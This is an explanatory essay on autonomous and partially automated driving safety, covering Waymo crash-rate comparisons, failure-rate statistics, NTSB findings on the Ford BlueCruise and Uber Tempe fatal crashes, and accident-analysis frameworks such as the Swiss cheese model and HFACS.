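The usual reply to Cummings is that a latent software error, once found, can be corrected in every car that runs the software. A human driver who hits a bus may become more careful, but other drivers learn little from the crash. Cruise installed its correction on all 300 affected cars within two days of the crash, and called an entire fleet's ability to improve quickly one of the great benefits of autonomous vehicles.

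The speed is an advantage, but a shared fault also affects the whole fleet at once. All 300 Cruise cars had carried the same faulty prediction. The correction also has to work. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that Austin's school district documented 19 passings of stopped school buses, and that its lawyer complained that five came after Waymo's letter of 5 November 2025 about software updates. Waymo did not finish installing the correction until 17 November, so some of those cars may still have had the old software. Old software is a less likely explanation for later passings, though at least one followed a remote worker's wrong answer.

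A better test of the word "merely" in Cummings's claim is whether driverless cars crash less than human drivers. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury than human drivers in the same areas (0.67 per million miles against 3.77) and 95% fewer causing serious injury or death. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault. At junctions, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, where human drivers would have had about 404 (a 96% reduction). The reduction was smallest for rear-end collisions, at 48% (88 against 169).

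The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body independent of Waymo, studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024 in *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*. It found that Waymo's cars had crashes serious enough to report to the police at a rate 68% lower than human drivers. The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco but 4% higher in Austin, where the figure is based on only about 555,000 miles, as Collision Repair Mag notes. The rate of injury crashes was 81% lower overall, close to Waymo's own figure.

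These results also weaken one of Cummings's criticisms, that self-driving cars appeared to have about twice the rear-end collision rate of cars driven by people. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did and were hit from behind 40% less often, according to Smart Cities Dive. Her figure may have been right for the mix of companies and software on the road at the time.

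The comparisons have limits, several of which Waymo acknowledges:

- They exclude freeways, where the cars in the June 2026 recall went wrong, and none of the cities has much snow.
- The human figures do not account for time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night.
- The benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. A comparison with sober, attentive ones would be less favourable, but nobody knows how many miles such drivers cover.
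- Only Waymo publishes enough mileage for a calculation of this kind, so the results do not apply to its competitors.

Newer human-driven cars are a harder benchmark because many can brake automatically. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for drivers in general and 90% lower than for drivers of the latest cars. Waymo collaborated on the study with the insurer Swiss Re.

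*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) includes other operators by comparing types of crash instead of crash rates. Crashes that involved no other vehicle made up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones, between 0.19 and 0.56 times as large depending on the definitions. In the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit another vehicle about once for every eight times they were hit, while human drivers did each about equally often. This method cannot show whether driverless cars crash more or less often overall.

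Jang also found that empty cars bias comparisons of injuries. About 52% of the driverless cars that crashed had no passengers, so nobody inside could be hurt. Among the crashes he compared, this accounted for about 42% of the apparent difference in how often a crash caused an injury. Some of Waymo's 82% reduction may therefore reflect empty seats rather than better driving. The institute's result for police-reportable crashes is less affected by this bias.

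Even with these reservations, the reductions are too large for "merely shifted" to describe Waymo's total number of crashes, though the phrase better describes where the remaining errors come from. Crash counts also leave out failures that happened to hurt nobody, such as driving past a school bus. They measure a whole service, including its remote workers, maps and weather restrictions, so they give little indication of how a similar controller would perform in a private car supervised by one driver.

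### How much a clean record proves

A developer would prefer to find latent errors before release, but road testing can establish very low failure rates only slowly. Suppose a controller fails at random at a constant rate of λ failures per hour. The probability of no failures in n hours is exp(−λn). To find the highest rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, set that probability to 5%:

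exp(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

After n hours without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. After 1,000 failure-free hours, the true rate could still be three per 1,000 hours. Showing that the rate is below one per million hours takes about three million hours without a failure, or almost three and a half years for a hundred cars driving day and night. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/n and the requirement to 4.7 million hours.

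The same rule applies to miles driven, and Waymo's figures illustrate its uses and limits. In three cities, Waymo's cars had no crashes that caused serious injury or death.

| City | Driverless miles | Upper bound per million miles (3/n) | Human rate per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

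The Los Angeles record is strong evidence of a lower crash rate than human drivers have. The evidence from Austin is borderline. The Atlanta record is equally clean but too short to rule out a higher rate than human drivers have, because they would have had only about two such crashes over the same distance.

The rule assumes that the test conditions match those of later use. Three million hours on dry, well-marked roads would not show how safely the controller drives in snow. The rule also assumes that the controller stays the same. Cruise's cars had driven more than a million driverless miles by the day of the bus crash, but only the miles since 12 January were driven with the software that caused the crash.

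Developers can still use some earlier evidence after they change a model. They can replay past failures in simulation against each new version, and if a change affects only parking, the motorway record remains informative. But it is harder to know what retraining affects, and a replay finds only the kinds of failure that somebody has already recorded. Waymo's first corrected release came eleven weeks after its first release with the school-bus fault. In that time, a hundred cars driving day and night would accumulate about 185,000 hours. If they had no failures, that would be enough to show that the failure rate was below about 16 per million hours.

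## Errors built into the supervisor's job

People also design the supervisor's job. They decide which hazards the driver has to catch alone, which lapses of attention the car will detect, and how fast it may travel while the driver's hands are off the wheel. These decisions can create a task that some drivers will predictably fail, even when every part of the car works as intended.

Two fatal crashes in early 2024 show this in unusual detail because each car had a camera pointed at the driver. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit stopped traffic at more than 70 mph while using the hands-free mode of BlueCruise, Ford's partial automation system. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs the crashes from the cars' recorders.

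### San Antonio and Philadelphia

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a man was driving a Ford back to Houston from San Antonio, Texas, on Interstate 10. He was travelling at 74.7 mph in the centre lane, in a 70 mph zone. A Honda CR-V had stopped in the same lane. Nobody knows why, although its driver had nearly four times the blood alcohol level at which Texas presumes a driver is drunk. The road was dry, lit and straight, and the Honda was in clear view for about 1,300 feet, or 12 seconds. Assuming the same hard braking as in the earlier example of a stopped car, the Ford's driver had more than nine seconds to start braking and still avoid a collision. Another motorist had just changed lanes and missed the Honda. The Ford hit the Honda without slowing and killed the Honda's driver.

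The Ford's driver had been following the central screen's directions to a charging station. In the last five seconds he alternated between the screen and the road, looking at the screen for a total of 4.0 seconds. His three glances at the road lasted 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. He told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all."

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., a 23-year-old was driving a Ford at 72.4 mph on Interstate 95 in Philadelphia, through a work zone with a 45 mph limit. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra, and both of the other drivers died. The NTSB estimates that the Ford driver's blood alcohol was 0.14 to 0.19 g/dL, above the legal limit of 0.08, and a blood test also found cannabis.

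Her eyes pointed ahead throughout the last five seconds. But a photograph the car's camera took two seconds before the crash shows her holding a dark rectangular object, probably a phone, at the top of the steering wheel. Phone records rule out a call or text message at that moment, but investigators could not examine the phone to find out whether she was using it for something else.

She had less time than the San Antonio driver. At her speed, the curve and crest of the road limited her view of the Elantra to about five seconds, and a car that swerved around it just ahead of her may have hidden it for part of that time. Her own car had been in hands-free mode for less than a minute and a half, so her inattention cannot have come from a long, dull period of supervision.

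Neither the drivers nor their cars braked or steered, although automatic emergency braking was switched on in both cars. In Philadelphia, the combined camera and radar system registered a stationary vehicle only 0.4 seconds before impact. It gave the detection a confidence of 0 on a scale of 0 to 5, and automatic braking required a 5. The software requested a collision warning in the last fifth of a second, too late to help.

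### The stopped car was the driver's problem

Above 65 mph, BlueCruise's cruise control does not slow for a stopped vehicle unless its sensors have previously seen that vehicle moving. Ford's engineers chose this behavior explicitly; it did not result from a gap in the training data. At long range, sensors can mistake an overpass or a road sign for a stopped car, and a car that brakes hard for an overpass may be hit from behind. The engineers faced the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as a human supervisor does. They avoided these false alarms by accepting that, at high speed, the cruise control would miss every stopped vehicle it had not seen moving.

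Emergency braking was a backup, but it would act only when the combined camera and radar data gave a high-confidence detection. Ford's representatives told investigators that they would not expect current systems to reach that confidence for a stationary vehicle at night and at high speed. Ford was therefore relying on the driver alone in the conditions of these two crashes.

Drivers had little way of knowing this. The owner's manual warns that the cruise control is not a collision avoidance system, but does not mention that it ignores stopped vehicles above 65 mph. It also says the system can detect vehicles ahead, including stationary ones, up to the car's top speed, though detection can be worse at night. The rule does not apply to a vehicle that the sensors have detected moving, so the car may stop smoothly behind traffic that halts in front of it. A driver who has watched this happen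 many times could reasonably expect the car to stop for a vehicle that was already stationary. On the Swedish test track, drivers similarly took good lane-keeping as a sign that the car would avoid an obstacle.

### How the attention monitor failed

The driver monitoring system in these cars used a camera on the steering column to track the driver's head and eyes. Its software assigned each gaze to a zone, such as the windshield, the central screen or the footwell, and counted only the windshield as attention to the road. It then worked as follows:

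1. When the driver's gaze left the windshield, a timer started.
2. After five seconds, the car displayed a warning and usually sounded a chime. If the driver was looking at the instruments, the chime came three seconds later.
3. If the driver still did not look up, the alerts became more insistent, and eventually the car braked to about 6 mph or to a stop.
4. A glance at the windshield of as little as 0.2 seconds normally set the timer back to zero.

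Because of the last rule, a driver can easily satisfy the others without watching the road. A driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.8 seconds and then back at the road for 0.2 could spend 96% of a journey looking elsewhere without getting an alert. At the San Antonio car's speed, a car would travel about 160 metres each time the driver looked away.

That driver's longest look at the screen in the final five seconds was 1.6 seconds, so the timer stayed well below five seconds. The software classed him as attentive throughout, with medium to high confidence.

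The monitor had already alerted him twice, 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. By the second alert, the Honda had been in view for about four seconds, and he still had time to stop. He evidently looked up, because the alerts did not escalate, but within three seconds he was dividing his time between the screen and the road again. The monitor could detect that his eyes had returned to the windshield, but not whether he had understood what was in front of him.

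A stricter monitor would add up short glances away from the road. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars in Europe, expects a warning when a driver has looked away for a total of ten seconds out of thirty, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. It also expects a warning after three continuous seconds of looking away. The NTSB calculates that the San Antonio driver looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, although the look that triggered the first alert must have begun before that period. His final glances at the road would not have reset the European count. The available records do not show where he was looking between the two alerts, so it is unclear whether the count would have produced another warning in time.

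The Philadelphia crash exposed a different weakness in the monitoring software. In November 2024, investigators seated a man in a parked Mach-E at a Ford facility, matched his position to the crash photograph, and had him hold a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Whenever he looked at the phone, upright or sideways, the software recorded his gaze as on the windshield. When he looked at the top of the wheel with no phone there, it correctly recorded his gaze as on the instruments.

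The camera faced the driver from the steering column, so it could not see an object between the top of the wheel and the windshield. It could estimate which way the driver's eyes were pointed, but not what they were focused on. The investigators tested only one person, who was three inches taller than the driver in the crash. Their test established that the monitor could miss a phone in this position, but not how often it would.

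The Philadelphia driver had received an alert 26 seconds before the crash, and the NTSB suspects that she held the phone where she did to avoid another. Whatever her motive, drivers have an incentive to move a phone from their lap to the steering wheel if the monitor alerts them in the first case but not the second.

The camera was also not designed to detect that she was drunk. Ford had a separate function for detecting drowsiness, but it looked for irregular steering by the driver, so it could not work while BlueCruise was steering.

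### Where and how fast the system may drive

Designers can also make the supervisor's job easier by restricting where and how fast the controller can operate. Hands-free BlueCruise works only on certain mapped highways with entrance and exit ramps, which Ford calls Blue Zones, and only up to 80 mph. The NTSB approves of the road restriction because the car enforces it rather than relying on drivers to follow instructions. The version that requires hands on the wheel works on most roads with suitable lane markings, at up to 113 mph.

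The restriction is mainly geographical. It did not tighten at night, above the speed at which the cruise control stopped responding to stationary vehicles, or in work zones where the lanes stayed open and wide enough.

The cars' Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control could adjust speed to the limit shown on road signs or in the car's map, but drivers could use BlueCruise without it or set it to allow up to 20 mph above the limit. The Philadelphia car was going 27 mph over, so the function was almost certainly off.

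With the same hard braking and a view of 524 feet, the formula from the earlier example of a stopped car gives a driver at 71 mph 2.8 seconds to start braking after the Elantra comes into view. The driver would have 3.4 seconds at 65 mph, the highest speed the function would have allowed, and 6.5 seconds at the 45 mph limit. Requiring drivers to use the function would therefore have achieved little unless Ford had also reduced the 20 mph tolerance. The NTSB recommended that Ford build tolerances into BlueCruise that are appropriate to the system's capabilities and the complexity of the traffic and road.

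Another option would be to cap hands-free driving at 65 mph, so that the cruise control could always respond to a stationary vehicle that it recognised. A cap would not have guaranteed a response in Philadelphia, where the sensors barely recognised the Elantra, but a lower speed would have given the sensors and the driver more time. Capped cars would travel more slowly than surrounding traffic on many highways, and some owners would turn the system off. That would be a loss only if partial automation prevents crashes, which is uncertain.

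### Separating the active and latent errors

The NTSB found that the probable cause of both crashes was the driver's failure to respond. In San Antonio, the driver failed to respond because of distraction, which the board attributed to overreliance on the automation. Contributing factors were the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda and the Honda's position in the lane. In Philadelphia, the driver failed to respond because of alcohol and distraction. Contributing factors were her speed and Ford's inadequate integration of speed control with BlueCruise.

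The report lists the attention monitor, the missing data and the lack of federal standards among its findings, but not in either statement of cause. The table groups the errors by kind and shows the role each played.

| Error | Made by | Kind | Part in the crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watching the navigation screen | San Antonio driver | Active | Main cause |
| Driving drunk, speeding and probably using a phone | Philadelphia driver | Active | Main cause, with speed contributing |
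| Speed limits that the system did not enforce | Ford | Latent | Contributed in Philadelphia |
| Cruise control that ignores stopped vehicles above 65 mph | Ford | Latent | Removed a possible response in both |
| A monitor that a brief glance resets and a phone can fool | Ford | Latent | Gave no alert in the last seconds of either |
| Emergency braking that the driver can switch off | Ford | Latent | None, as it was on in both cars |
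| Missing crash data | Ford and federal regulators | Latent | None, but it hampered the investigation |
| No federal performance standards for these functions | Federal regulators | Latent | Left the design to Ford; effect on these crashes unknown |

Two of these latent errors did not contribute to either crash. One of them, the option to switch off emergency braking, is still worth removing because another driver may use it and then look away, but these crashes don't show how much harm it does.

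Missing data can make all the other errors take longer to correct. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later, from the NTSB. Its data transmissions did not indicate whether an airbag had deployed. The San Antonio car's main BlueCruise recorder stored nothing about the crash, and the Philadelphia car's recorder kept only two seconds of data from before the impact, too little to establish when the car ahead had swerved.

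NHTSA requires manufacturers to report serious crashes in which partial automation was active within the 30 seconds before the crash, but they can report only the crashes they know about. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Ford submitted 35 reports and Tesla submitted 2,439. Tesla learned of most of its cases through data sent by the cars. A company with few reports may be finding fewer of its crashes, so these counts can't be used to determine whose system crashes more often.

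In 2017 the NTSB asked the Department of Transportation to define the data that cars should record about their automation, and NHTSA to apply that definition to new vehicles. In 2025 NHTSA dropped a planned first step towards recording such data. Since 2022 the European Union has required new models to record the state of their safety systems.

The United States also had no minimum standard for emergency braking when Ford built these cars. A standard adopted in 2024 will apply to most new vehicles from September 2029. There is still no federal standard for driver monitoring, although the NTSB asked for one in 2020, and without one it is hard to say what a good system is. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and the magazine Consumer Reports both rated BlueCruise favourably against its competitors, which suggests that Ford's design was better than many others despite these gaps.

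Although the NTSB put the drivers first among the causes, it addressed none of its six new recommendations to drivers. In letters dated 14 April 2026, it sent one to the Department of Transportation, three to NHTSA and two to Ford, and asked for replies within 90 days (NTSB, 2026). The board cannot order the changes it recommends. When it announced its findings, its chairwoman, Jennifer Homendy, said that manufacturers and regulators must ensure these technologies keep all road users safe (NTSB press release, 2026).

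### "No defect" and the drunk driver

The timer reset after 0.2 seconds because Ford designed it to, so Ford's reply that investigators found no defect or equipment failure does not address the criticism. The NTSB did find no pre-existing mechanical defect in either car, and neither had an outstanding recall. Apart from the recorder that stored nothing in San Antonio, the equipment appears to have worked largely as Ford intended.

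Ford has a better argument about false alarms. It told investigators that its approach to the risk of false detections was consistent with the rest of the industry, and unnecessary braking at 75 mph can also kill people. That danger is a good reason for caution about automatic braking at high speed, but it does not explain why the manual omitted the 65 mph rule or why such a short glance should count as attention.

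The case for blaming the driver is strongest in the Philadelphia crash. She drank before driving, travelled 27 mph over the limit through a work zone, and was probably looking at a phone. BlueCruise did not make her do any of these things, and she might have killed someone even in a car without it. One can accept that the monitor was flawed and still object to calling her the victim of a badly designed job. A manufacturer also cannot anticipate every way people will misuse a car.

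But drunk driving is a common form of misuse. Between 2020 and 2023, about 30% of American traffic deaths occurred in crashes involving a drunk driver. Ford could be sure that some of its customers would drive drunk, even though it could not know which ones. Holding this driver responsible does not settle what Ford should have done, because the two people she killed had no say in her choices. A speed limit enforced by the car could have protected them without her cooperation. The NTSB concluded that at 45 mph the car's warning and braking systems would have been more likely to alert her sooner or make the crash less severe. How the law should divide the cost between driver and manufacturer is a separate question.

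It is harder to put all the blame on the San Antonio driver. Police found no sign that he was drunk, he knew the system well, and the screen he was watching was part of the car. Watching the road was his responsibility, and after each of two warnings he looked up but then looked away again. But in the last five seconds, each of his glances at the screen was shorter than the two-second maximum that NHTSA recommends for the design of such displays. His error was to keep looking back at the screen, and the monitor could not detect that pattern.

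### From Williston to comma.ai

The same combination of errors appeared in the first fatal crash involving partial automation that the NTSB investigated. On 7 May 2016, near Williston, Florida, a Tesla Model S using Autopilot drove under the trailer of a lorry turning across its path, killing the Tesla's driver. Autopilot judged drivers' attention by sensing force on the steering wheel. According to the NTSB's Ford report, it had been on for 37 minutes of the journey and had detected the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds. NHTSA closed its own investigation in 2017 without identifying a defect.

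In *Driver error or designer error* (2018), Banks, Plant and Stanton reanalysed the crash using the perceptual cycle model, in which people's expectations guide where they look and what they do, and what they then perceive changes their expectations. Long periods of successful automated driving can teach a driver to expect the automation to keep working, and if the car gives no sign that it has missed a hazard, nothing corrects that expectation. They therefore argued that "designer error" could describe the crash better than "driver error".

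Their analysis explains how an experienced driver might fail to respond, but the Tesla's driver died, so they had to infer what he expected. The label also risks replacing one single cause with another, when the lorry driver had failed to give way and the Tesla's driver had received warnings to keep his hands on the wheel.

After Williston, the NTSB asked six manufacturers to confine partial automation to the conditions it was designed for and to find a better way of checking drivers' attention than measuring force on the steering wheel. Ford was not one of the six, because it did not yet sell such a system. By 2024, Ford's hands-free BlueCruise worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to track the driver's eyes. These measures addressed the most obvious weaknesses exposed at Williston, but drivers could still look away for too long. A manufacturer that copies the last investigation's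 remedies without testing how drivers get around them may have the same problem.

An investigation of comma.ai, opened in September 2026, involves a different division of work. The company sells a device that owners attach to an existing car, and its openpilot software uses a trained model to help steer and control speed. One company designed the car and its emergency brakes, another supplies the controller and the camera that monitors the driver, and the owner combines them. Responsibility for checking that the parts work safely together is therefore less clear than it was at Ford. An open investigation does not establish that comma.ai made an error, and it is too early to count the case as another Williston.

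### Training and doctrine: Patriot and AEGIS

Employers shape supervision through training and rules as well as equipment. Kahn and colleagues' report on automation bias compares two American air defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. Both can detect, track and fire at incoming targets with little human involvement. Both followed rules that engineers had written and were not learned controllers, so the comparison concerns the supervisors rather than the technology.

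During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three aircrew. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later found that the system had operated largely automatically and that its crews had been trained to trust the software. With only seconds to decide, a crew trained this way had little chance of noticing that the software had mistaken a friendly aircraft for a missile. The operators' failure to stop the launches was an active error, but the Army's training and operating procedures had created the conditions for it.

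The Navy gave the crews of AEGIS ships a more active role. Commanders set rules in advance, called doctrine, that specify which threats the system may engage and when it must wait for a person's approval. They can allow more automation against a mass missile attack and less when civilian aircraft are nearby. Crews practise using these settings, so choosing how much to delegate is part of their job.

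The comparison is not controlled, because the Patriot units were operating in crowded airspace under the threat of ballistic missiles, and a ship's crew may have more information about its surroundings. Greater human involvement can also fail. In 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes*, an AEGIS cruiser, shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people. They believed it was descending to attack, although the ship's system had correctly recorded that it was climbing.

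A private driver has no commander to choose the right mode for a work zone at night and no instructor to rehearse failures with. A car company can try to make up for some of this with training, but it cannot make owners practise or stop them from lending the car to someone untrained. For the general public, limits on speed, place and inattention have to be built into the car to work reliably.

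## Analysing an accident as a failure of successive defences

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber controlled the car's software, brakes and route and, unlike the maker of a private car, could also train, film and dismiss its operator. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) documents weaknesses at almost every point where the company could have prevented the death, so the crash is a good test for methods that treat an accident as the failure of several defences in turn.

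### The last 5.6 seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own self-driving system. At 9:58 p.m. it was driving itself at about 44 mph in the right-hand lane of a dry, lit road, with one operator in the driver's seat. A 49-year-old woman was crossing from the left, pushing a bicycle, at a place with no crosswalk. The system detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away.

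To avoid her, the software also had to predict where she was going. It predicted each object's path from its category, a typical goal and its recent movement. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would travel along that lane, and it treated an unknown object as stationary. Whenever an object's classification changed, the software discarded the record of its earlier positions.

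| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
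| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Judging by the lane widths, she covered about 30 feet in that time, a brisk walking pace. Software that kept her earlier positions would have had several seconds of evidence that she was heading for the car's lane. Uber's software had a category for pedestrians but never applied it to her. It also did not assign pedestrians the goal of crossing a road away from a crosswalk. It could predict such a crossing only from a person's movement, and only while it kept classifying that person as a pedestrian.

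The software planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later that was no longer possible. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software held back its response for one second, without alerting the operator, while it checked whether the hazard was real. Uber had added this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and begin to slow the car gradually. The alert came 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit her at 39 mph.

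Removing the delay alone would have helped only a little. The car was about 22 metres from her when the emergency began. Its deceleration could increase by at most 5 m/s³, so it would have taken 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s². Even if the car had begun braking at once, it would have hit her at about 35 mph. With the limit of 20 m/s³ that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. These estimates ignore any lag in the brakes.

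The Volvo also had its own automatic emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritise competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's path. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo's simulations assumed ideal sensors, but Thatcham Research, a British organisation, later tested the same model of car on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

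Uber and Volvo had solved both compatibility problems by the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, nine months after the crash.

### The operator and her employer

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. On an earlier lap, she looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash, looked up with one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records show that she had not.

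The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The pedestrian would have come into such an operator's normal view 3.9 seconds before impact, and the board calculated that full braking within the next 1.9 seconds would have stopped the car in time. The earlier formula for a stopped car allows about 2.6 seconds to brake, because a braking car covers less ground than one at constant speed. Drivers in highly urgent takeover experiments took an average of 2.25 seconds to respond, so even an attentive operator would have had little time to spare.

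Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. The driver watched the road while the other person recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then replaced the laptop with a simpler tablet and gave both jobs to the driver, which allowed it to run more cars. The driver now had to look away from the road to record an event, and no longer had a colleague who might spot a hazard or object to the driver using a phone.

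Cameras filmed the operators, and using a phone while driving was grounds for dismissal, but supervisors rarely reviewed the footage, usually only after someone reported an infraction. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's reviews still identified 18 operators who had broken the phone rule. Uber dismissed nine and retrained the others. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's footage before the crash. The division had no safety department or formal safety plan, and its head of operations was also its safety manager, with no experience in safety management.

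The board determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed three contributing failures by Uber: inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against complacency. It attributed all three to a poor safety culture. The other contributing factors it listed were Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The board included the software's failure to predict the pedestrian's path in its findings but not in its statement of probable cause. Prosecutors later charged the operator, although the board does not assign legal blame.

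### Slices of cheese and levels of failure

In Reason's Swiss cheese model, each defence is a slice with holes that open, close and move, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up. Active errors open some holes, and latent conditions open others or keep them open for years. In Tempe, the defences included the software's prediction, its emergency response, Volvo's brakes, the operator, the second operator and the company's camera checks. Uber had removed two of these defences before the trip began.

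The model does not tell an investigator which slices to look for or what counts as a hole. Scott Shappell and Douglas Wiegmann developed the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS) for US naval aviation to supply that detail. It has four levels:

- **Unsafe acts** are what the people at the controls did wrong. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), a review of methods from other industries, gives the subdivisions. Errors can be decision errors, skill-based errors or perceptual errors, and violations can be routine or exceptional.
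- **Preconditions** include the operator's mental and physical state, teamwork, equipment and surroundings.
- **Unsafe supervision** covers poor oversight, badly planned work and known problems that supervisors left uncorrected.
- **Organisational influences** are the company's use of resources, its climate and its procedures.

An analyst begins with the unsafe act closest to the accident and works upward, asking at each level what made the failure below it more likely. The analyst then assigns each finding to a category. Because every analyst uses the same categories, a safety department can count the findings in each one across hundreds of accidents and see which weaknesses recur. This is much harder to do with narrative reports.

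### Coding the crash

The table gives one possible HFACS coding of the NTSB's Tempe findings, with an alternative that another analyst could defend. The NTSB did not use HFACS in its investigation.

| Level | Finding | Category | Alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe acts | The operator watched a show on her phone | Routine violation | Exceptional violation |
| Preconditions | She had become complacent about the automation | Adverse mental state | None, if the phone is the only evidence |
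| Preconditions | The software gave no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact | Technological environment | Organisational process |
| Unsafe supervision | Supervisors rarely reviewed the camera footage | Inadequate supervision | Organisational process |
| Unsafe supervision | One operator did the work of two | Badly planned operations | Resource management |
| Organisational influences | Uber had no safety department or formal safety plan | Organisational process | Organisational climate |
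| Organisational influences | Uber disabled Volvo's emergency braking without fully replacing it | Organisational process | Technological environment |
| No clear level | The software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions | Uncertain | Any of three levels |
| Outside the scheme | Arizona did not review Uber's plans for testing | None | External influence, in versions with a fifth level |

The operator's phone use is hard to classify as a routine or an exceptional violation. In HFACS, a violation is routine if it is habitual and management tolerates it. The 18 operators whom Uber caught suggest a habit among the staff, and the infrequent checks look like tolerance, but Uber dismissed half of those it caught. It is unknown whether this operator had watched shows on earlier trips. The classification affects the remedy, because a routine violation calls for changes in management, while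 an exceptional one calls for measures aimed at the individual.

The evidence for complacency is partly circular. The board described the operator's long distraction as a typical effect of complacency, then used complacency to explain the distraction. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, so experience had plausibly taught her to trust the car. But she may also have been bored, or used her phone just as much when driving her own car. Placing complacency one level above the phone use makes it look like a separate finding, although both rest largely on the same video.

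Some conditions arise outside the company. The central reservation had decorative brick paths that looked like a walkway to the point where she crossed, although signs directed pedestrians to the crosswalk. Investigators could not establish how she had reached the reservation. After the crash, the city replaced the bricks with rocks that are hard to walk on.

### Where the software's error belongs

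The discarded positions are the hardest finding to place in HFACS, because it classifies human mistakes. If the software counts as the driver, its failure to predict her path resembles an unsafe act, but calling its output a perceptual error doesn't identify who should have acted differently. The engineers who designed the tracking did make a choice, but they made it long before the crash, and the lowest level of HFACS is for people at the controls.

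An analyst could instead call the fault a precondition, as part of the operator's technological environment. That label would suit an accident in which a faulty display misled the driver, but this operator was not watching the car's behaviour, and the tracking fault did not cause the phone use. A third option is to call the fault an organisational influence, because Uber had no adequate process for assessing what its software could not do. This is close to the board's view, but the label would fit almost any software fault at any company and would not help an engineer find the rule that erased an object's history.

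Each choice also suggests a different repair. An analyst who sees an unsafe act will want better tracking, one who sees a precondition may want to tell operators about the weakness, and one who sees an organisational influence will want a new risk assessment. Uber eventually changed both the software and the organisation. In Uber's own simulation, the September 2018 software classified the pedestrian correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time.

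Cummings has proposed the Taxonomy for AI Hazard Analysis, which covers such faults. Her work on it includes *Identifying AI Hazards and Responsibility Gaps* (2025). Like the original Swiss cheese model, the taxonomy uses layers, but its layers represent the oversight, design, maintenance and testing of the AI. She intends it to complement the original model in settings where a person and an AI system work together.

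In Tempe, the erased history would be a design fault. Failing to discover it during some 50,000 trips along the route would belong under testing, and the decision to run the system with Volvo's brakes disabled could belong under design or oversight. These headings are more useful to an engineer than "organisational process" because they identify the stage of work that needs to change. But the boundaries between them are uncertain. Two analysts might file the missing goal for jaywalkers under different headings, because Uber's engineers could have caught it when they wrote the specification or when they chose the tests.

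In *Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (2022), Carl Macrae reanalysed the published investigation reports on the Tempe crash and grouped the sources of risk as structural, organisational, technological, epistemic and cultural. The epistemic category, which concerns knowledge, has no direct counterpart in HFACS. It suits this crash because the company's training prepared operators for jaywalking pedestrians, but its software did not account for them crossing. Because Macrae derived the five categories from this one crash, they naturally fit it, and only other accidents can show whether they are the right ones.

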